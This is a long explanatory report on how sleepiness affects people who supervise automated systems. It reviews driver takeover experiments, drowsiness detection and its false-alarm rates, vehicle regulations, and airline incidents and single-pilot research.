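Evidence from the road is much less systematic. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. The videos suggest that drivers do fall asleep in these cars, but not how often, and Electrek has reported that some owners film themselves misusing FSD to attract attention. The sample is also biased because a driver who falls asleep in a manual car usually leaves the road before anyone can film her, and people are unlikely to post a video of a sleeping driver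 who went on to crash. The videos therefore can't show whether assistance prevented these drivers from crashing or caused them to fall asleep.

Tesla's crash statistics compare FSD with human driving in general. According to Senator Markey's office, American lawmakers asked NHTSA in 2026 whether it had independently checked the company's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer. Even if the claims are right, drowsy drivers are a small share of the total, so the result for them could be very different from the average.

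The lawmakers also asked about Tesla's use of a "five-second disengagement window", which seems to mean that a crash counts against FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds. If so, the figures would miss crashes caused by the kind of delayed reactions that Saxby and colleagues found in drivers two and a half minutes after automation had ended. Those crashes would count as manual driving and make FSD look safer by comparison.

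NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could help. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency told the company to supply monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, and it used a longer window of 15 seconds to decide which crashes count. However, the investigation is about whether FSD warns drivers properly in glare, fog and dust, and its nine crashes happened in poor visibility. Krishnamoorthi separately asked the agency how many crashes since January 2024 had involved drowsy or inattentive drivers using Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) or FSD. That count would be useful, but to test the defence of the message, researchers would also need to know how many miles people drove drowsy with the system on and with it off.

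## Sleepy drivers asked to take back control

Conditional driving automation (level 3) drives the car on certain roads and lets the driver stop watching the road, which partial automation such as Tesla's FSD does not allow. The driver must still be ready to resume control when the system issues a takeover request. A driver can therefore use the system as intended and still be too sleepy to drive when the request comes.

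### From the alarm to the first useful action

A takeover usually starts with a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks at the road and puts her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals. She then has to work out how fast the car is going, which lanes are free and why the request came, before she steers, brakes or carries on. The steps can overlap or happen out of order, so she may switch off the automation before she understands the scene.

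Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite research in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A loud alarm can set off a reflex in someone half asleep, but it does little to speed up deciding whether the next lane is free, which takes several glances and some thought.

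Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This doesn't measure whether the input was a good one, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds is still recorded as having taken over quickly.

The time budget is how long the driver has between the request to take back control and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Researchers often set it at seven seconds. Across 520 cases from earlier research, drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control, but some drivers take much longer.

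### Sixty drivers and a sudden downpour

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, tested 60 drivers in a simulator in Braunschweig. Half had slept just under five hours and came between 8 p.m. and midnight. The others had slept almost eight hours and came during the day. Within each group, half drove manually and half used conditional automation on a motorway at 120 km/h, with nothing else to do. The researchers told the drivers with automation that they did not have to monitor it constantly.

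Trained raters watched the drivers through an infrared camera and scored their tiredness every five minutes, from 0 (alert) to 8 (nodding off). At level 3, "moderately tired", drivers closed their eyes for half a second to a second at a time or stared without blinking. The ratings in this table come from *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, a conference abstract by the same researchers:

| Group | Average rating after 15 minutes | When half had become moderately tired |
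|---|---|---|
| Automated, short sleep | 3.1 | After 20 to 25 minutes |
| Automated, normal sleep | 1.6 | After about 35 minutes |
| Manual, short sleep | 1.2 | After about 40 minutes |
| Manual, normal sleep | 0.7 | Not within the hour |

Well-rested drivers with automation became moderately tired slightly sooner than short sleepers who drove themselves. Some drivers with automation fell asleep. The scale may exaggerate the difference a little, because one sign of full alertness was holding the wheel at ten to two, which drivers with automation had no reason to do. But hand position can't explain long eye closures, and the result agrees with what Flynn-Evans and colleagues found when people supervised a self-driving car.

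The takeover request came with a burst of heavy rain. Five seconds later, the car ahead braked sharply from 120 to 80 km/h. Short sleepers got the request once they were moderately tired, and the others got it after about an hour. Manual drivers heard a warning at the same point.

UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a fuller account from the German insurers' accident research body, shows how quickly 90% of the drivers with automation completed each step. They looked at the road within a second, had their hands and feet in place within three to four seconds, and switched off the automation within six to seven. They had glanced at the mirror and the speedometer within 12 to 15 seconds.

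Short sleepers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for people who had slept normally. The difference was only marginally significant, and about 30% of the short sleepers accounted for it. Both groups were tired by then, so UDV used an earlier experiment to compare them with alert drivers. In most respects, the tired drivers took about as long as alert drivers who had been absorbed in another task.

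A late glance at the speedometer is a doubtful sign that a driver was slow to grasp the situation, though Vogelpohl and colleagues treated it as one. Manual drivers took 10.4 seconds on average to look, compared with 12.2 seconds with automation, and they had less need to look because they had been controlling the speed themselves. The published test result (F = 9.0, p < 0.01) also doesn't seem to fit these averages. With so much variation between drivers, a gap of 1.8 seconds among 54 people would normally give an F of about 1.4, which is far from significant. Unless the researchers transformed the times before testing them, one of the figures is probably wrong.

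Drivers with automation handled the braking car about as well as manual drivers. They were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake, perhaps because they hadn't worked out whether the next lane was free, or because they were being careful in the rain. UDV concluded that an automated drive that gives the driver nothing to do should last no more than 15 minutes, and that 12 to 15 seconds' warning is enough for most tired drivers.

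### Drowsy drivers who reacted just as fast

Other experiments confirm that long automated drives make people sleepy, but their results differ on what happens next. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared manual driving, automated driving with a memory task, and 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing to do. Drivers were most fatigued after the 50 minutes, when 80% had signs of sleepiness and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

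*Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Khan, 2025) found that fatigue made steering less stable after a takeover but did not slow the driver's response. *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (Zhao) found that higher fatigue scores went with rougher driving after the request (a correlation of about 0.49), while reaction times were much less sensitive to fatigue. A computer model estimated those scores from facial temperature and radar readings of heartbeat and breathing. Both papers are student theses, but they reached similar conclusions using different methods.

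Two carmakers tested people who were much drowsier. For *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer at BMW brought 22 people to a simulator at 6 a.m. after about 4.3 hours of sleep. Each time a driver reached a new level of fatigue, the researchers triggered a takeover. In the harder version, drivers had to change lanes around moving roadworks while another car approached.

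In the harder version, average takeover time fell from 2.97 seconds when drivers were alert to 1.75 seconds when they were very sleepy, then rose to 3.17 seconds when they were starting to fall asleep. Fatigue is unlikely to have made anyone faster, and the drivers went through the levels of sleepiness in order, so they had more practice at each one, a problem that also affected the Navy sonar experiment. The slowing at the end is also uncertain, because only four of the takeovers came from people who were falling asleep.

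In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues took 31 Audi employees onto a motorway. Each participant sat in the left-hand seat of a right-hand-drive car, with a dummy wheel and pedals, while an investigator behind a curtain drove. Participants listened to relaxing music and were told not to fall asleep. Even so, 63% became extremely drowsy, after an average of 42 minutes, and showed signs such as closing their eyes for four seconds or more. Participants had not lost sleep beforehand, and the drives took place in the daytime.

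Participants who went through all three stages of the test put their hands on the wheel after 1.74 seconds when alert and 1.49 seconds when extremely drowsy. They also steered slightly sooner when drowsy. Neither difference was significant, but with only eight or nine people, the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Some drowsy participants made a startled sound when the request came, and Weinbeer and colleagues suggested that they might have reacted quickly because they were startled.

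The task was also very simple. When brake lights appeared on screens attached to the dashboard, participants had to turn the dummy wheel to the left. They had practised this and expected it. Because the wheel did not control the car, the task could not show whether an extremely drowsy driver would have changed lanes safely.

### Waking a driver who is asleep

A driver who has fallen asleep also faces sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, this grogginess is worse after waking from deep sleep, in the early morning, or after earlier sleep loss. All three conditions could easily apply to someone who dozes off while an automated car drives her home from a night shift.

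Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, let 31 drivers sleep in a simulator, confirmed with brain recordings that they were asleep, and then woke them. When the drivers took back control 15 seconds after waking, they made more errors than when they were alert. They kept to their lane very badly for the first three minutes but then recovered quickly. Their speed was less steady for at least ten minutes.

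More time helps with the takeover itself. *Resync* (2021) summarises two experiments by Wörle's group in which sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds, but 60 seconds seemed to be enough for a takeover. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), by Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, nine people who had napped and were under no time pressure took a minute and a half on average to switch to manual driving, and the slowest took about three and a half minutes.

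A short nap is not necessarily safer than a long one. In *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep, then woke them. Takeover times rose with the length of the nap, but driving errors did not. Errors depended on how deeply people had been sleeping, and someone short of sleep can reach deep sleep quickly.

Slow takeovers and driving errors were linked to different stages of sleep. In a second paper on the experiment, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig and colleagues report that takeover times rose most clearly after people woke from the lightest stage. Driving errors rose after the deeper stages, when the increase in takeover time was not significant. After deeper sleep, drivers' hearts beat faster while their brain activity was still sluggish, perhaps because having to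 drive immediately was stressful. Stress might help a driver reach the button quickly without helping her drive well. But the researchers could not assign people to a sleep stage, so those who slept deeply may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments are set side by side:

| Experiment | Driver's state | Time pressure | Speed of takeover | Quality of control |
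|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelpohl and colleagues | Moderately tired | Car ahead braked after 5 seconds | Slightly slower after short sleep | No clear impairment |
| Kreuzmair and colleagues | Alert to falling asleep | Car stopped itself in about 9 seconds | Faster, until drivers began to fall asleep | No significant change in braking or cornering forces |
| Weinbeer and colleagues | Alert to extremely drowsy | Brake lights shown for up to 7 seconds | No significant change | Not measured |
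| Wörle and colleagues | Woken from sleep | 15 seconds | About 3 seconds slower in their research | More errors, poor lane keeping |
| Tomzig and colleagues | Woken after up to an hour | 30 seconds | Slower, mainly after light sleep | More errors after deeper sleep |

Drowsy people who are still awake can usually react within a few seconds, at least when they expect an alarm and the response is simple. Clear failures appear mainly after people have actually fallen asleep, and in measures of how people drive. The drivers who had slept did worse despite having more time to respond than most of the drowsy ones, so extra time can't explain why the drowsy drivers did better.

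Researchers know less about how well drowsy drivers would handle a complicated takeover. Pan, Logan and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* and criticised the field for using too few kinds of takeover and too little driving on real roads. Every participant in these experiments also knew that a takeover might come. A driver who has not had to take over in six months may react much more slowly.

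### Detecting drowsiness from eyes and steering

If sleepy drivers can't be relied on to take back control, the car could try to detect sleepiness. In a manually driven car, software can look for signs such as drifting in the lane or long periods without steering followed by a sharp correction. These signs disappear when the automation steers, so the car has to monitor the driver instead.

Most systems track the eyelids with a camera. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are closed. Kreuzmair and colleagues calculated it over three-minute windows, using both a camera and tiny copper coils attached to the eyelids. The two measurements correlated at only 0.59, although they came from the same eyes at the same time. PERCLOS correlated at 0.47 with an expert's rating of sleepiness, compared with 0.60 for a measure based on the last 15 blinks.

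Sleepiness is hard to judge from some people's faces. Weinbeer and colleagues had to exclude one participant whose eyes were always narrowed. Poor lighting or anything that covers the eyes can also make it harder to judge. Coyne (2025), in *Merging psychology and technology*, argues that behavioural signs don't always reveal subtler fatigue. Coyne also found that fatigue during a long automated drive came in peaks with brief recoveries in between, so a driver who looks fine at one moment may not be fine five minutes later.

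Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms if few drivers are drowsy. Suppose 1% of drivers on a daytime road are dangerously drowsy, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of alert drivers. Out of 10,000 drivers:

- 100 are drowsy, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are alert, and the detector flags 495 of them.
- Of the 585 alerts, only 90, or about 15%, are correct.

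Drivers who get five or six false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore all of the alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make about 48% of alarms correct, but doing so usually means missing more drowsy drivers.

A much larger share of alerts would be correct on long automated drives, where drowsiness is common. If half of the 10,000 drivers were drowsy, the original detector would flag 4,500 of them and 250 alert drivers, so about 95% of its alerts would be correct. Published accuracy figures often come from experiments that deliberately made many participants drowsy, so they can greatly overstate how reliable a detector's alerts would be on an ordinary morning commute.

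A detector also checks the driver many times during one trip. If it checked an alert driver once a minute, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, she would have about a 45% chance of at least one in an hour. That assumes the errors are independent, but in practice someone with narrow eyes might get alarms constantly while most people get none.

### What the rules require

EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The drowsiness system must warn drivers whose sleepiness is equivalent to 8 or more on the Karolinska scale, about the level that the Navy sonar operators reached after a night awake. The rules do not require the car to stop or to block driving.

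UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. It requires the car to check that the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened, and to confirm that she is available by detecting at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes or deliberate movements of the head or body. If the car can't confirm that she is available, it warns her and then issues a takeover request. If she doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car brings itself to a controlled stop, normally starting at least ten seconds after the request.

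These checks should catch a driver who is fast asleep, but many drowsy drivers would probably pass them. The moderately tired drivers in Braunschweig still blinked and moved around. The raters counted some body movements, such as rubbing the face and stretching, as signs of tiredness.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that the driver must supervise. It requires the car to monitor whether she is still engaged, for example by checking her hands and where she is looking, and to give stronger warnings if she isn't. A drowsy driver can keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes pointed at the road, as many participants in Flynn-Evans and colleagues' study presumably did.

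### A driver can trust the car correctly and still be unfit

None of these takeover experiments shows that tired people rely on automation too much. The Braunschweig drivers were allowed not to watch the road, and the automation drove correctly until it issued a takeover request. They accepted no wrong output and skipped no check that was part of their job. They were sleepy when the request came, and teaching them exactly how reliable the system was would not have kept them awake.

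Telling drivers to trust the car less could make things worse if they respond by monitoring it for an hour, because monitoring is also tiring. It would be better to give them advice about their own condition, such as not to use the system as a substitute for sleep.

A sleepy driver is a reasonable fallback when the car can predict the handover minutes in advance. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 15 seconds, 2 kilometres in one minute and 6 kilometres in three minutes. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, so the car could wake the driver and give her time to recover. The car usually can't predict a failed sensor or a sudden downpour that early. For those cases, it needs a better way to reach safety without her than stopping in a motorway lane in heavy rain.

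Liang and colleagues note that longer warnings also have a drawback, since drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose adjusting the time budget to the driver and the situation, which would depend on detecting drowsiness accurately. The car could also keep helping after the driver takes over, as UDV recommends. Someone who has just woken up may press the button within seconds but need help staying in her lane for several minutes, so help that ended when she pressed the button would end too early.

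It may be easier to keep drivers from getting drowsy in the first place. Games and other tasks help people stay alert, but Pan and colleagues found that they also made takeovers worse. UDV suggests a task that the car controls and can stop when the driver has to take over. Pan and colleagues also report that voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving kept people more alert and improved their takeovers. Regular manual driving would also keep drivers in practice, which seemed to help the Berlin operators who had stabilised the capsule by hand. But people buy these systems to avoid driving, and tired drivers may be the least willing to take their turn.

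## Fatigued airline crews monitoring automated flight

Unlike the drivers in those experiments, airline pilots train regularly for failures, work in pairs and have legal limits on their hours. But they spend far longer supervising automation. On a long flight, the autopilot can be on from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing, and the crew's main job during that time is to check that it is following the intended route.

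### What a crew watches in cruise

An airliner's autopilot has several modes, and the crew has to keep track of which one is on. In an Airbus A320's navigation mode, it follows the route the pilots have programmed. In heading mode, it flies in one compass direction until someone changes the setting, so it can take an aircraft far off its route even when it is working perfectly. In May 1983, an airliner strayed 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) off track with its autopilot in heading mode. The crew missed the deviation at two successive waypoints, and thought that complacency, boredom and fatigue on all-night flights over water were probably the causes.

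Pilots also compare the remaining fuel with the plan, check the engine instruments, watch for storms and answer air traffic controllers. Many faults set off an alert, but some do not. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the example of false GPS signals, which can make the aircraft display the wrong position without any warning. Whether the pilots notice depends on their training, experience and alertness.

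Cruising at night combines three sources of fatigue. A pilot who gets up at 7 a.m. and takes off at 11 p.m. has been awake for 20 hours by 3 a.m. Her body clock is then close to its low point, and if nothing goes wrong, she has very little to do.

Automation can draw pilots' attention away from the flight even without sleep loss. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which researchers interrupted pilots during an approach to ask what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots were not interacting with the system, their minds wandered more. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

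Gouraud and colleagues also cite a study of incident reports in a NASA database. Of the incidents where the researchers suspected over-reliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance. This is weaker evidence of a link than it may seem, because the researchers had to judge both from the same short account. For example, if a pilot writes that she didn't notice the autopilot had disconnected, that one sentence describes both a lapse of vigilance and apparent over-reliance.

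### Batik Air 6723: both pilots asleep

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air A320 were asleep at the same time on a flight carrying 153 passengers from Kendari to Jakarta. The *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes their recent sleep in detail.

The captain got up at about 5:30 a.m. the day before the flight and slept from about 8 to 10 p.m. before leaving for the airport. The first officer, who was moving house and had month-old twins, tried to sleep from 7 p.m. to midnight but woke several times to help with the babies. He told the captain before departure that he had not rested enough. They left Jakarta at 3:14 a.m., flew to Kendari, and took off for the return flight just after 7 a.m. Jakarta time.

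Once the plane reached cruising altitude, the captain took a nap with the first officer's agreement. He woke at 8:22 and offered the first officer a turn, but the first officer declined, and the captain went back to sleep. The first officer was now doing both pilots' jobs. To avoid bad weather, he switched the autopilot from navigation to heading mode and eventually set it to 250°. At 8:43 he answered a controller, and a few moments later he fell asleep.

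The autopilot held 250° as instructed. Controllers called the aircraft 14 times and asked other crews to try contacting it. After 28 minutes without a transmission, the captain woke up and saw that they were off their route. *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*, a summary of the incident, gives the deviation as about 80 nautical miles. Within six seconds of the captain asking the first officer about their direction, someone had set a new heading. The captain told controllers that the crew had experienced a radio problem, and the flight landed normally.

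Nobody could have judged how tired these pilots were from how long they had been awake. The first officer fell asleep less than nine hours after getting up, despite a half-hour nap on the outward flight. The captain had got up less than eleven hours earlier, but apart from his naps in the cockpit, he had slept for only two of the previous 27 hours.

KNKT also blamed the body clock. It cited an international aviation manual that puts the body's low point at 5:20 a.m. on average for pilots who sleep at night, and at about 8:08 a.m. for pilots who work nights. The first officer fell asleep 35 minutes after the later time. However, the body clock adjusts slowly, and both men had slept at normal hours the night before, so the earlier time probably fits them better. Lack of sleep seems a stronger explanation than the body clock.

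KNKT named three contributing factors: the airline's lack of detailed guidance on managing fatigue, the pilots' decision to fly while tired and with disrupted body clocks, and the lack of a detailed procedure for checking the cockpit. It was probably right to leave out reliance on automation. The first officer stopped monitoring the autopilot because he fell asleep, not because he decided it needed no watching. The captain chose to sleep, but he left the flight to the first officer, who had told him he was short of rest. Nobody was checking the autopilot, but it gave no wrong output for the pilots to accept.

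### China Airlines 006: an autopilot that hid the problem

Investigators blamed over-reliance on automation after a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet off California on 19 February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a crew that had spent almost the whole flight monitoring automated systems.

At the time of the accident, it was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, which the aircraft had left for Los Angeles almost ten hours earlier. The captain had taken five hours off during the flight, slept in a bunk for about two of them, and returned to duty about two hours before the accident. If he had got up at his usual time of 7 or 8 a.m., his day had begun 18 or 19 hours before the accident.

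The outer engine on the right wing lost power, and the other engines pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, so its ability to correct the imbalance was limited. The aircraft stayed almost level while the autopilot approached that limit.

The captain left the autopilot on for three minutes and 40 seconds and concentrated on the falling airspeed. Apart from the airspeed, the clearest sign of trouble was the control wheel, which had turned about 23° to the left. He did not normally include the wheel in his scan, and he could not feel it move because he wasn't holding it. When he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived into cloud. He became spatially disoriented and regained control only at about 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after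 switching off the autopilot. Two people suffered serious injuries.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It did not mention fatigue in either finding, though the investigators had considered boredom, monotony and the body clock. They found little if any evidence that these had impaired the flight engineer, and thought the first officer's performance was unaffected.

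The first officer had been off for only three hours, less than the captain or the flight engineer, yet he noticed both the falling airspeed and the roll to the right and told the captain. This is only one crew, and nobody established how much he had slept, but the case doesn't suggest that the least rested person watched the instruments least.

This accident includes all three steps that matter for reliance: the captain accepted what the autopilot was doing, didn't check how much it was correcting, and then took over an aircraft that was already nearly out of control. A rested captain could have made the same mistakes. The autopilot's corrections masked the problem, and the captain's training had recommended disconnecting it when an engine failed.

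### Asiana 214: fatigue and reliance on the same list

Investigators mentioned both fatigue and over-reliance on automation after Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall while landing in San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on the Boeing 777 died. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the time of the crash as about 11:28 a.m., which was 3:28 a.m. in Seoul, where the flight had begun.

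The Asiana pilots expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, to maintain their speed, but it was in a mode that did not do this. The aircraft came in too low and too slow. Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reports that the NTSB blamed the crew for not monitoring airspeed and altitude and for waiting too long to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and the pilots' fatigue, which had probably degraded their performance. In GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), acting NTSB chairman Chris Hart said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand".

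The board did not conclude that fatigue had caused the over-reliance. A well-rested pilot who misunderstood the autothrottle in the same way would also have expected it to maintain speed. Fatigue more plausibly explains why the crew did not notice the airspeed falling on the display in time, but there were other reasons too. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying had never attempted a visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance on the descent path, and he felt stressed. An NTSB investigator also listed workload, surprise and confusion about roles among the crew's problems. Because the approach was busy, it is poor evidence of what tired crews do in a quiet cruise.

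More accident reports would not settle whether fatigue increases reliance on automation. Investigators study flights that went wrong, knowing how they ended, and rarely hear about tired crews who noticed falling airspeed and corrected it. If pilots respond to fatigue by checking more, as the Berlin operators did, most of the evidence would be in uneventful flights that nobody investigates.

### Time off, naps and a second pilot

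Airlines try to prevent fatigue mainly by limiting hours. Batik Air's limits, which follow Indonesian regulations, allow a two-pilot crew up to 14 hours on duty and 9 hours of flying in any 24 hours. Pilots must have at least 9 hours of rest before their next duty and 24 hours off in every seven days. The captain of flight 6723 had been off for 35 hours and the first officer for 53, so both were well within the limits.

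These rules guarantee pilots time off, but pilots may not use it to sleep. The first officer spent much of his time off moving house. At the airport, both pilots passed a nurse's blood pressure and alcohol checks. The airline also expected pilots to assess their own fitness with a checklist that included fatigue, but gave them no detailed guidance on how to do so. The laboratory studies of sleep loss found that people judge their own impairment poorly, so a better checklist might not have been enough.

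Investigators may not be able to tell how tired a pilot was from records of time off. The captain of UPS flight 1354, a cargo flight that crashed in Alabama in August 2013, had flown three six-day trips in the previous two months, each followed by at least seven days off. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that he napped before going on duty on Monday night, two nights before the crash, and also had 80 minutes available to rest in an airport sleep room. His wife said he had been healthy and happy. This evidence counts against chronic fatigue, but it doesn't establish how alert he was shortly before dawn on the day of the crash.

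If pilots become tired during a flight, one can take a controlled rest, which is a planned nap in the cockpit seat. Rutten and colleagues describe the European guidance, which limits the nap to 45 minutes and then gives the pilot 20 minutes to recover from sleep inertia before taking the controls again. The crew brief each other before and after the nap. The senior cabin crew member knows when the nap should end, and the cabin crew stay in frequent contact with the pilot who is awake.

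The Batik captain's naps had few of these safeguards. He slept for up to 45 minutes, woke briefly, and then slept for almost 50 more, leaving the flight to a first officer who was also short of sleep. The airline required flight attendants to check the cockpit every 30 minutes but had no detailed procedure for these checks. A flight attendant counted an intercom conversation with the first officer about turbulence as a check. The first officer fell asleep about 14 minutes later, and nobody checked again before the captain woke up.

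Longer flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. In Indonesia, adding one pilot raises the duty limit from 14 to 16 hours, provided that nobody spends more than 12 hours on the flight deck. The longer working day therefore offsets some of the benefit of the extra rest. Rest on board is also less restorative than the scheduled hours imply. The China Airlines captain slept for about two of the five hours he had off, and the NTSB did not consider rest in flight equal to sleep at home or in a hotel.

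The other main defence is cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. Fatigue can weaken cross-checking more than it weakens either pilot. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of missing a falling airspeed, both will miss it 1% of the time. If fatigue triples each pilot's chance to 30%, the chance that both miss it rises ninefold, to 9%. Two pilots who have worked the same night may also be sleepiest at the same time, which would make their mistakes less independent.

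### The case for leaving one pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. The manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for long stretches of cruise, and that new technology, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Long-haul flights could then carry fewer pilots.

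Controlled rest already leaves one pilot in charge for up to 45 minutes, plus the recovery time. The proposed periods would last two to two and a half hours and be a planned part of the flight. They would give pilots more opportunity to sleep, which could leave them more alert for the landing, but Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether pilots would be better rested.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested this in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. They hoped to test ten crews twice each, but recruitment was difficult and they tested only five, once each.

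The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half to four hours of sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. These are the average ratings of their captains:

| Time alone at the controls | Sleepiness (1 to 9) | Workload (1 to 5) | Boredom (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
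| 30 minutes | 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 60 minutes | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 minutes | 8.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 120 minutes | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 150 minutes | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Within half an hour, both captains were as sleepy as the Navy sonar operators after a night awake. The improvement at two hours seems to come from one captain, since the spread of the ratings implies that one rated his sleepiness 8 and the other 3. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone.

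These figures are only a rough indication because so few people took part, and the experiment may have made the captains sleepier than they would be on a real flight. They could not have coffee, food or sugary drinks. Some moved less and called the cabin or controllers less often because they didn't want to wake their colleague. This could easily happen on real flights too, because the things a lone pilot does to stay awake may disturb a colleague trying to sleep.

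The researchers measured performance only after a simulated engine fire, when both pilots were awake, and did not measure how well the captains monitored the aircraft. The experiment shows that lone pilots can become very sleepy, but not whether they looked at the instruments less or trusted the autopilot more.

### Waking the other pilot

The other three crews had to end the rest period early. After 67 minutes, a controller told the captain that the destination airport had closed, so he had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire.

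These crews took the first steps against the fire about as quickly as the two crews whose first officers had been awake for an hour. They pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9. They took much longer to clear the warning, at 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3. Most of that gap came from one crew that took 11 minutes, and the last step was not urgent.

One of the three first officers did not consider himself fit to act after waking, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The average times do not reflect this loss of cross-checking. The test was also fairly easy, because the first officers had already been awake for almost four minutes when the fire began, and the two whose sleep the researchers recorded had woken from light sleep.

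Like the drivers who woke up in automated cars, pilots who have just woken may react quickly but still make poor decisions. Rutten and colleagues' final report allows for up to 35 minutes of sleep inertia, but pilots in a second simulator experiment found it hard to keep a woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed period, and thought this especially unrealistic if that colleague was the captain. Some emergencies would also leave no time to recover from sleep inertia. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

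The second experiment also included an error that cross-checking caught. During a simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. EASA had warned that the experiment would have too few participants to estimate how often such errors happen.

### Who notices if the lone pilot falls asleep?

The Batik incident shows what can happen when one pilot accidentally falls asleep while the other is sleeping as agreed. Manufacturers have said that aircraft designed for a lone pilot would have systems to detect incapacitation, including sleep. They did not give the EASA project's researchers any details, so the team could not judge how well those systems would work.

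Another pilot's watchfulness is hard to match. In a 1971 study of subtle incapacitation, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice that something was wrong with their colleague. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average, and up to 15, to discover a pilot who fell asleep at a random moment. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Eyelid cameras would have the same weaknesses in a cockpit as in a car. Requiring the pilot to respond at intervals would avoid those weaknesses but could interrupt her work.

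A second pilot meets the human standard only while awake and paying attention. In an online survey for the EASA project, European pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of incapacitation or impairment, and many said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. A technical system that is worse than an alert second pilot could therefore still be useful alongside a tired one.

### EASA's conclusion

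EASA concluded in 2025 that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two in current cockpits. Its main concerns were incapacitation monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physical needs. Physical needs are a concern because healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, while the planned period with one pilot alone could last two and a half hours.

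The experiments were too small to show whether flying with one pilot in cruise would be dangerous, and the manufacturers had withheld details of some of the systems meant to reduce the risk. But since the manufacturers want to remove an existing safeguard, they should have to show that the replacement works. Flights with relief crews cannot supply that evidence, because two pilots remain on duty. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* that data from such flights cannot predict how monotony or sleep in flight would affect a lone pilot's alertness.

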